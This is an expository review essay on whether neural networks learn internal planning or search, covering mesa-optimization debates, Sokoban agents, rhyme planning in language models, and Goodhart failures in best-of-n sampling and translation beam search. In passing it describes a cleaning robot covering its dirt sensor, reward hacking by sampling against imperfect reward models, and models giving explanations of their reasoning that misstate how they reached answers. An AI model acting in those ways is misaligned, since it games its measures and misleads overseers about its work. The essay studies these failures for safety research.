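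Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) reached the same result with a different method in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. They plotted how far each outcome shifted an agent's preference against how strong that preference already was. A learner that updates stored values reacts most strongly to a reward it didn't expect, whereas a latent-state learner that is nearly certain reacts only a little to a single surprise. The trained network's curves resembled those of the latent-state learner rather than a model-based one, apart from small distortions caused by how the network stored the past. Earlier in training, the network resembled no strategy known to the researchers. The study used new networks rather than the one from 2018, but with the same kind of training and the same task.

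The difference between a planner and a latent-state learner would matter if the task changed. Suppose A and B swap destinations after training. The latent-state agent still correctly infers when *b* is more likely to give a reward and still chooses B, which now leads to *a* four times out of five. Once it is sure which state is better, it is rewarded 32 per cent of the time instead of 68. A planner that keeps track of where its actions lead would recover. The loss comes entirely from a stored rule that no longer fits the task, not from a search exploiting an error.

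Experimenters can build such changes into the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task for animals that includes them.

The task in that study repeatedly reverses which action usually leads where, so no fixed rule for choosing an action from the location of recent rewards keeps working. A network with enough practice could still track two hidden facts, where the rewards are and where the actions lead, and store the right action for each of the four combinations. An older test, outcome devaluation, changes something that training never varied. A rat learns to press two levers for pellets of different flavours, and the experimenter then makes one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness away from the levers. If the rat avoids the lever for that flavour without first pressing it again, it must have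 represented what the lever leads to.

### Mesa-search and mesa-control

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued over what results like those of 2018 showed. An essay had described them as learning algorithms emerging spontaneously, and some readers thought the frozen network was a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that runs its own search. Demski at first called the results significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common, then revised this to a small amount.

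Demski divided the possibilities using the distinction between selection and control. Mesa-search is a search inside the trained network, while mesa-control steers towards a goal without searching, perhaps by simple rules like a thermostat's. Demski accepted that the frozen network might be doing only mesa-control. He still thought it more worrying than a set of fixed rules, because an agent that keeps learning can adapt to new situations and behave in ways nobody has seen from it before.

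Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that the results were unsurprising. He argued that an agent facing slot machines with unknown odds has to try them and then use the better one, just as an agent playing the video game Pong has to look at the ball. Any good policy for the task would do this, so he considered the results almost no evidence that the network's weights encode a search. Shah expected any intelligent trained system to learn without changes to its weights, but he thought this followed from what intelligence means.

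Demski largely agreed, and used the weather to show why the boundary is blurred. A predictor that has learned that rain usually lasts will expect more rain after one wet day. If longer wet spells are harder to break, each further wet day improves its forecasts, which looks like learning although the predictor is only applying one fixed pattern. If the patterns keep changing, a good predictor has to adapt so widely that it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm, though neither it nor the simpler predictors have to compare plans.

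The participants also discussed why training would build a second learner inside the first. Demski suggested that the training algorithm might be too slow or its rewards too rare. Another participant pointed out that the training algorithm can't respond to an action until the agent has taken it, so the network itself has to do any learning needed to choose the action. A third replied that programmers could update the weights after every step, and thought the reason was just that weights are an awkward place to keep a tally of wins and losses. All these explanations require a memory and a rule for updating it, and the latent-state strategy has both. The later studies of the two-step task therefore support Shah's view that success with frozen weights isn't evidence of search.

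### What a capable agent must know

The agents in those experiments had one task each. The behavior of an agent that can follow many different instructions gives more evidence of what it has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that under certain conditions such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, no matter how its designers built or trained it.

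The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of tasks, such as "find the engineer, then raise the alarm", or a choice between several sequences. The theorem describes the agent's competence by *n*, the length of the longest sequences it can handle, and δ, its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

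The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a robot's push moves a mug as intended, but can only watch what the robot chooses. The robot can succeed either by pressing a green button and then making 100 pushes of which at most *k* work, or by pressing a red button and then making 100 pushes of which more than *k* work. If the true rate is 30 per cent, a competent robot presses red when *k* is 10 and green when *k* is 90. It switches from red to green when *k* is about 30, which gives the engineer the rate. Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole model.

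An imperfect robot may press the wrong button when both results are about equally likely, which blurs the estimate. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *P* at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, this limit is about 0.07 for sequences of 101 sub-goals and 0.007 for 10,001. An agent that manages very long sequences must therefore have an accurate model even if it fails often. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the limit for 101 sub-goals is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself, so a competent agent can be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

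Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing useful about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only good at reaching goals in a single step. Such an agent has to pick the action that is more likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely. Similarly, the latent-state agent's choices show that B is the better way to reach *b*, but not that B works 80 per cent of the time.

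*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below a half. The mug bets show why, since a robot that knew nothing about mugs and tossed a coin to choose its button would still succeed at least half as often as the best robot. The paper also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

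These theorems establish what information an agent's choices contain, but not how the agent arrives at them. In principle, a huge lookup table could store the best action for every goal and history. An engineer could recover a model from it with the same bets, even though the table never predicts or compares anything. Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a model. Demski's guess was about controllers that *reason* from a model, and the theorems don't show that an agent does this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for anything from a predictor of the next state to a video generator.

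The method infers the agent's model from its behaviour and goal, so it also requires the goal as an input. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related technique, instead infers the goal from the behaviour and the model. If a cleaning robot covers its dirt sensor, an engineer who assumes that its goal is a clean floor will conclude that its model is wrong. That would be right about planner C, the robot with the faulty model, but wrong about planner A, whose goal was high sensor readings.

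### A plan inside a Sokoban player

Researchers have studied the internals of one kind of model-free agent closely enough to see how it chooses its moves. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled room until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on this game. Their network, called a DRC, keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board. Each update changes a square's numbers based mainly on those of its neighbours, and the network carries the results over to the next time step. The DRC(3,3) version stacks three such layers and runs through them three times before every move. The network has no built-in simulator of the game or tree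 of moves.

These agents solve more puzzles if the experimenter first makes them stand still for a few steps. Bush and colleagues confirmed this with up to five "thinking steps" on puzzles harder than those the agent had trained on. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues found the same effect in DRC(1,1), a smaller network that has a single layer, makes one pass per move and plays less well. They also noticed that agents sometimes walk in circles before a difficult stretch, even though every step carries a small penalty, and that they do so less if given thinking steps first.

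Better play after a pause is weak evidence of planning, because extra computing time also helps many processes that compare no alternatives, such as Newton's method. Probes like those used on Leela's network provide stronger evidence. For each square, Bush and colleagues trained one probe to read the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to read the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These directions, drawn as arrows on the board, form a route for the player and for every box. Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe for the boxes and found that it predicted the boxes' later movements better after each thinking step, so the network was using the time to improve its plan. The small network did this too, but its plans reached only a short way ahead.

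Both teams then changed the plan to see whether the agent used it. They altered the activations so that the arrows on some squares pointed another way, and the agent's moves changed accordingly. Bush and colleagues could, for example, make it take a longer route than it otherwise would have.

Bush and colleagues watched the arrows marking the agent's plan spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. They compared this to a bidirectional search that works on many parts of the board at once. The agent sometimes planned a short route first, then replaced it with a longer one when the short one did not work.

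*Interpreting Learned Search* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) traces part of the mechanism. Some of the network's channels each represent pushes in one direction, and a high value on a square means that the agent plans to push a box that way from there. Learned connections extend these values to the square where the box would end up, so they work as a small model of the game. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another branch can replace them.

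This comes close to Demski's guess. The network predicts where pushes lead, grows competing branches and keeps the one with the strongest values. Unlike AlphaZero's search, it considers pieces of routes rather than complete plans, and it develops them all together on one board. It is less clear whether the network ever holds two complete plans and compares their final outcomes, so the case is not quite settled under a strict definition of internal planning. Bush and colleagues do count it as planning by their own test.

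The Sokoban network's objective is harder to locate than its plan. AlphaZero has a value head that an engineer can inspect separately, but the Sokoban network seems to score a path by the strength of the same activations that represent it. The targets also matter because they determine where the backward paths start. An engineer who wanted the agent to prefer shorter solutions could not simply rewrite a scoring function.

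Some of the network's possible failures have little to do with Goodhart's law. It plans each box's route largely separately, so two routes that look good on their own may conflict. Without enough time to think, it may also push a nearby box onto a target and block the others, which extra thinking steps help prevent. A Goodhart failure could occur if the network overvalued a bad branch, because more thinking could strengthen that branch and make the agent play worse. Performance improved on average with up to five thinking steps, so such errors can't have outweighed the benefits overall, but thinking may still have hurt performance on some puzzles.

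### Does training favour search?

Both kinds of agent learned by model-free training, yet the two-step agent seems to apply a rule to an estimate, while the Sokoban agent runs something like a search. Their tasks explain much of the difference. In the two-step task, one hidden fact determines the best action, and planning earns no more reward than the latent-state habit. In Sokoban, four boxes and a player can occupy an empty 8-by-8 room in about 38 million ways, and every puzzle has different walls and targets. DRC(3,3) has about 1.3 million weights, so it can't store an answer for each position, but a procedure that computes the answer when needed takes much less storage.

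In the 2020 debate, some participants made this argument more precise by asking what the smallest circuit for a task would do. A lookup table for *m*-bit inputs can need 2*ᵐ* entries, while a circuit that searches needs to be only slightly larger than the number of steps in the search. The smallest circuit should therefore search when the search takes much less than exponential time, and memorise otherwise.

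But gradient descent doesn't minimize circuit size. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* points out that the argument from compactness is much weaker if every candidate program uses a fixed amount of computation and training puts little pressure on length. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers and weights whether or not it searches, so a shorter program saves nothing, and a search may need more steps than the network has layers. Recurrence weakens this objection somewhat. A DRC can repeat a procedure without extra weights because it uses the same ones at every pass, and it can continue on the next move where it left off.

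Shah doubted that trained networks would search, because heuristics get similar results with less computation and developers select strongly for efficiency. Participants in these debates pointed to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the complicated video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 very well with no search built in. One participant added that nobody knew whether the programs' recurrent memory was carrying out a search, but thought it unlikely. As in the two-step task, good play can't show whether a program is searching internally.

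Results from the Sokoban agents suggest that both pressures can act on one network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of thinking steps appeared early in training and later faded, but only on the easier puzzles. Training may first have produced a general procedure and then replaced it with heuristics that need less computation wherever those worked well enough. Or the benefit may have faded because an agent that already solves nearly all the easy puzzles has little left to gain from thinking longer.

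## Language models: planning inside the network and search around it

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its network reads the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass.

Selection could happen inside a forward pass, if the network compares several continuations before choosing a token. It could also happen in the text, if the model writes several attempts at a problem and keeps one. Or an outer program could have the model write many complete answers, score them and keep the best. Researchers can read the outer program's scoring function and the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. To study a forward pass, they need probes and interventions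 like those used on Leela and the Sokoban agents.

Like Leela's network, most language models are transformers, so their fixed number of layers limits how long a search can run in one forward pass. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) adds that each layer has its own weights. If a search used the same evaluator several times in a row, the network would have to learn a separate copy for each use.

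### A rhyme chosen before the line

In a 2025 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have started a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have chosen the rhyme first and written the line to fit.

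To find out, the team built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of features that are each active for some recognisable concept. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Several important ones were active at the line break, before the second line began. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the second line, through features that are active before comparisons.

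The researchers then changed these features in the real network. With "rabbit" suppressed at the line break, the model wrote that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with its end. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. For example, a line in a poem about moonlight now included "a lone white rabbit". In the carrot experiment, the same intervention had no effect at other positions in the text.

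This is good evidence that the network held two candidates at once and that its choice shaped the line, but there is less evidence about how it chose. Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the network predicts how a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out and compares it with one ending in "habit". It may just pick the word whose features are more active. They found no separate part that scores the candidates, and as in the Sokoban network, a candidate's strength may also be its score. Once the model has a target word, it works towards it, which is closer to Ngo's picture of steering at a target than to a planner that ranks outcomes. The team also found planned words in only about half the poems, either because its tools missed the rest or because the model doesn't always plan.

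### Rhymes in other models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment. Three studies from 2026 ran similar tests on open models, with conflicting results on how common such planning is.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The first, forward planning, is that the network represents a later word and this representation causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the network to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. A network that represents "Austin" while it writes "The capital of Texas is" meets only the first condition, because it would have written "is" without that representation.

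The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that expects to write "accountant" needs to write "an" first. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an", and the smallest always wrote "a". Removing the features for "accountant" made the correct article less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed. In a similar task, smaller models computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

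The same models showed little backward planning in couplets, writing most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break caused the network to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by altering the first line's sound features, but the words before the rhyme did not lead up to the new sound any better than the original words had.

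In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that planning of this sort is universal. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the models fill in the missing word. The prompt "And stood for years, enduring every" no longer includes "brick", the word to rhyme with. If a model still tends to write "trick", the remaining words must make that ending likely. All the models filled in the original rhyme more often than chance would explain, though the effect was weaker in small models.

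Maar and colleagues tested whether a line alone makes its rhyme likely, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the network towards the new rhyme while it filled the gap. That push may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after either line. Hanna and Ameisen also tested models from only one family.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can find information that a model does not appear to use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the other two models, including one with 70 billion parameters, almost none did. Those models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, and the information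 at the line break had no detectable effect. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between the models is large.

Maar and colleagues could steer every model by altering its activations at the last word of the first line, but only a few by altering them at the line break. Steering at the last word doesn't establish that planning is universal, because changing how a network represents a last word such as "brick" may change the word it has to rhyme with without changing any plan.

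The definitions of planning in these three studies don't require a network to compare options. A model that represents one rhyme and writes towards it counts as planning, even if it represents no alternative. The pair "rabbit" and "habit" is still the most suggestive evidence of internal planning in the strict sense, which requires choosing between options, but it comes from a single couplet.

Any planning also seems to be local. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models as they wrote out their reasoning and likewise found little information about later steps, except in tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. A probe can miss information stored in a form it can't read, so these results make long hidden plans less likely but don't rule them out.

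### Searching a graph in one pass

With rhymes, it is unclear what the alternatives are, so some researchers use puzzles with alternatives they can count. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a start, a goal and a list of one-way links between numbered points. The network had to name the next point on a route from start to goal without writing anything first, so any search had to happen in a single forward pass.

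The results depended heavily on the training examples. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only a step or two away, and a network trained on these failed when it had to look further. When the researchers made short and long routes equally common and removed features that allowed shortcuts, a six-layer network reached nearly perfect accuracy. A version trained on problems that required up to 12 steps of lookahead also solved problems that required 13 or 14, but not those that required more.

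The team then traced how the trained networks found their answers. For each point, the network stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges some of these sets. Suppose the links run from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. The network starts with these single links. One layer can combine them to record that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, and the next can combine those two facts to record that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered can double with every layer, so the search needs far fewer layers than the path has steps.

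If the network then outputs a neighbouring point whose set contains the goal, it is comparing actions by where they lead, which is internal planning. The objective is easy to find because it is the goal point in the input, and the evaluation only checks whether a point leads there. This leaves very little room for Goodhart failures, because the network fails by not computing far enough rather than by following a misleading score.

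Fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and making the network larger didn't help. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of deciding whether two points are connected, and traced part of a similar difficulty to the training data. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this problem for graphs up to 3*ᴸ* steps across, or 27 steps with three layers. A network trained on graphs within that limit learns the exact method, while one trained on larger graphs learns to guess from how many links each point has. Ordinary transformers also learned the exact method when trained only on graphs within the limit.

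In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested much larger models. Each problem is a star-shaped graph with several equally long branches leaving a centre. The goal is the tip of one branch, and the model has to name the first point on the way there. Nothing near the centre shows which branch is right. Each model was trained only on problems of one depth, with feedback only on whether its final answer was correct.

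A tiny transformer could learn problems that needed three hidden steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but it reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Each figure is the greatest depth at which the model did detectably better than guessing, so it overstates the depth the model can handle reliably. Newer models may reach further.

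The models have more trouble finding the method than carrying it out. Models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, while models trained on five-step problems could sometimes solve ones with eight. Saparov's networks were trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, so they could learn a short search first and then extend it.

The tiny transformer appears to start at the goal and trace the route back to the centre. A star has only one path from the goal back to the centre, so this method gives the right answer without comparing branches. When the larger models failed at greater depths, they mostly named a point on the correct branch but too far from the centre, as if they had traced back from the goal and stopped early.

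### Reasoning in writing

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can compute in one forward pass, but the model can get past this limit by writing text. Each new forward pass can read everything the model has written, so the text serves as memory and the model can continue for thousands of steps.

Suppose a model has to make 26 from the numbers 3, 5 and 7. It writes that 3 × 5 + 7 is 22, which is too low, then that 5 × 7 − 3 is 32, which is too high, then that 3 × 7 + 5 is 26, and it gives this last expression as its answer. The text contains the target, three candidates and a score for each. If the user sees only the answer, this fits Demski's description of selection almost exactly, because the failed attempts use only computing time. For a longer problem, the model can write down partial solutions, reject one that fails, go back to the last point where it had a choice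 and try something else.

The target comes from the user's request, and the model scores options by writing phrases such as "too low", so the network doesn't need to contain a utility function. An engineer who looked only for a scoring module among the weights would miss this selection process, which is visible in the text the model writes.

The text a model writes about its reasoning may also be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from others in its training data, and learned to add in some other way. Such a mismatch can easily arise in an explanation given afterwards, but it can also occur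 in reasoning written before an answer. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged towards wrong answers often wrote reasoning that justified them. In such cases the model had settled on the answer before writing the reasoning, so the apparent weighing of options did not determine it.

The best evidence that written steps can contribute to a model's computation comes from problems too long for a forward pass. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the route back from the goal, the models solved problems of 20 steps, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates. Without writing, no model managed more than eight steps. Most of the computation must therefore have depended on the text. That inference is weaker for easy problems, where the network may already have the answer and the text may add nothing. The experiment also doesn't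 test whether writing lets a model search, because tracing a star backwards involves no alternatives.

Saparov and colleagues tested written search by training small transformers to continue a depth-first search, which follows one route until it hits a dead end and then returns to the last point with an untried link. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, because each step is simple. Learning still got harder as the graphs grew, since each step required finding an untried link in a longer list. Larger networks had no advantage once the researchers accounted for the extra computation.

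Errors can enter a written search through its checks. Suppose one attempt in 100 is right, and the model stops at the first attempt that passes its own check. If the check accepts every right attempt and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, the accepted attempt is right only about 17 per cent of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise this figure, because wrong attempts keep passing at the same rate. A check that accepted only 0.5 per cent of wrong attempts would raise it to about 67 per cent. The monitor that blocks plans until one passes has the same problem, but here the same network writes both the plans and the verdicts, so it may repeat in the check the mistake it made in the attempt.

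### Sampling many answers

The simplest outer search is best-of-*n*. A program has the model write *n* separate answers to the same question, a scorer rates each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest rating. The scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, or a verifier, which checks whether the answer is correct. In verifier-guided search, the verifier also scores unfinished answers. The program might ask for eight possible first steps of a proof, keep the two with the highest scores, ask for eight continuations of each, and so on.

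With a perfect verifier, such as a program that checks formal proofs, more samples can only help. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 63 per cent with 100 attempts and 99 per cent with 500. An imperfect scorer introduces the optimizer's curse, and the answers can get worse past some number of samples.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured this with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a mix of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard), using values of *n* up to 512. The proxy was a reward model's score, and the true measure was whether the answer was correct.

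| Test | Best accuracy at any *n* | Accuracy at *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual answers. The reward model is fairly accurate on typical answers, but a large sample also contains unusual ones that it overrates, for instance because of their formatting. Their remedy resembles the uncertainty penalties for robots. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. When that network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so the program lowers the answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.1 per cent on GSM8K and 11.0 per cent on BBH-Hard.

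They also had the program ignore the reward model and return whichever answer the second network found most typical. That gave 80.3 per cent on GSM8K and 22.1 per cent on BBH-Hard, twice the result of using the score and the penalty together. So on those tasks, the reward model made results worse even with the penalty. The figures show how badly best-of-*n* can go wrong, but they come from one small language model and mainly one reward model, so they are weak evidence of how often it does.

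*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a simple explanation for why accuracy rises and then falls. Best-of-*n* succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores of the two groups mostly decide this when there are few samples, but the spread of the scores matters more when there are many, because the winner then comes from the extreme end of one group or the other. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones eventually win, for the same reason that the lander's exotic burns did.

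For normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

*n*\* = exp((*μ*_c − *μ*_w)² / (2(*σ*_w − *σ*_c)²))

where *μ* is a group's average score, *σ* its standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, *n*\* is about 3,000. If theirs is 1.5, it is about 7. A modest difference in spread can therefore decide whether a program may safely draw thousands of samples or only a handful. The formula gives a rough scale and not the exact peak.

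Quality doesn't always follow this curve as the number of samples increases. Yano and colleagues describe four patterns, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) had already listed: quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The early trend therefore doesn't reveal the later one, so a developer who tests up to 16 samples can't assume that 500 will be better.

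Yano and colleagues propose stopping early. Their program fits two bell curves to the scores without knowing which answers are right, treats the curve with the higher average as the scores of the right answers, and uses the formula to decide when to stop. That assumption is false when the reward model scores wrong answers higher on average, and even a few samples do harm in that case.

Best-of-*n* is also used to control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies a model that turns images and instructions into actions. The model proposes several candidate actions, and a verifier scores them for safety and progress on the task. As the number of candidates grew, the system increasingly picked actions whose scores were too optimistic. Choosing randomly among 75 candidates while favouring those with higher scores, much as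 a quantilizer does, helped only modestly. No single degree of randomness was best both for finishing tasks safely and for avoiding violations under every type of scoring error tested.

### Better search, worse translations

The same problem had appeared years earlier in machine translation, where the proxy was the probability that the translating network itself gave each possible translation. The network calculates this by multiplying the probabilities of the translation's tokens. The usual aim was to find the most probable translation, but checking them all is impossible, so programs used beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the best few unfinished ones at each step. The model seemed good and the search crude, so it was natural to blame bad translations on the search.

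Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search for the exact translation to which a model gives the highest probability. Every added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so an unfinished translation can only become less probable. Once its probability drops below that of a finished translation, the program can discard it and every translation that begins with it. They used this search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and compared the results with those of weaker searches. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, and the beam search kept ten unfinished translations. The true measure here is BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

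| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one. A short calculation shows how this can happen. If a network gives each token of a good 30-token translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. If the network also gives stopping at once an unreasonable but small probability of 1 in 10,000, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. The problem gets worse with length, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens the empty translation was nearly always the most probable.

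Beam search had avoided the empty translation because it was too weak to find it. Even with a beam size of 100, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6 per cent of sentences, and translations had already begun to get worse and shorter before the beam reached that size. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that translation quality peaks at a beam size of ten. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the systems needed "just the right amount" of search errors, which they found highly unsatisfactory.

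Simple changes to the score didn't fix the underlying problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, exact search tended to return translations not much longer than that minimum. Dividing the log probability by the length gave translations of about the right length, but on the sentences where they could test it, exact search still scored slightly lower than ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0). A stronger translation network gave the empty translation the highest score less often, but still did so for about a quarter of the sentences.

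The same study distinguishes search errors from model errors, which helps show where a fault lies. A search error occurs when the program fails to find the option with the highest score, and a model error occurs when a bad option has the highest score. Better search removes search errors and exposes model errors. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) argues that researchers should evaluate a translation network separately from the search they use with it, because a weak search can hide faults in the network's scores.

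### When nobody can find a utility function

The translation network had learned to predict text. It had no utility function, and its probabilities weren't meant to measure quality. The program around it used those probabilities as a utility function when it searched for the most probable translation. If the program had instead sampled a translation at random from the same network, there would have been no definite proxy to over-optimise. Goodhart's law applies to the outer search, whatever happens inside the network.

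Demski's first inference is from the presence of a utility function to the presence of a search, so it doesn't apply to systems without a utility function. Those systems may still select among options. To search in writing, a language model needs only a target in the prompt and a habit of checking its attempts against that target. Claude 3.5 Haiku also represented two candidate rhymes internally, although nobody has found a part of the model that scores them. The lack of an identifiable utility function is therefore no evidence that a system doesn't plan.

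The second inference, from having a model to planning with it, is weaker for a language model than for a robot. A language model mainly predicts the next token, and it can output a prediction directly without planning, as the decision transformer does. The theorem about world models in capable agents doesn't support the inference either, because it concerns what an agent knows, not how it chooses. The forward-pass experiments found some planning, but most of it was short, task-specific and consistent with following a single candidate.

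Even when selection happens inside a forward pass, it is hard to say what Goodhart's law would mean there, because the law applies only when a measure differs from the goal. A small model that writes "there are 1 dog" has failed to look ahead, not over-optimised a measure. If a network settled on a bad rhyme because the features for it were too strong, an observer could call their strength a proxy for a good line, but this would be an interpretation, like saying that the missile that hit the flare had been aiming at heat.

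Failing to find a search inside a network is only weak evidence that none exists, as NicholasKees and janus point out. A learned search may work through constraints instead of listing complete solutions, much as a chess player first looks for threats that any good move must answer. It may also solve simplified parts of the problem that don't refer to the final goal. Nobody knows what form the objective of such a search would take. A probe that finds no candidate solutions rules out only those stored in a form it can read.
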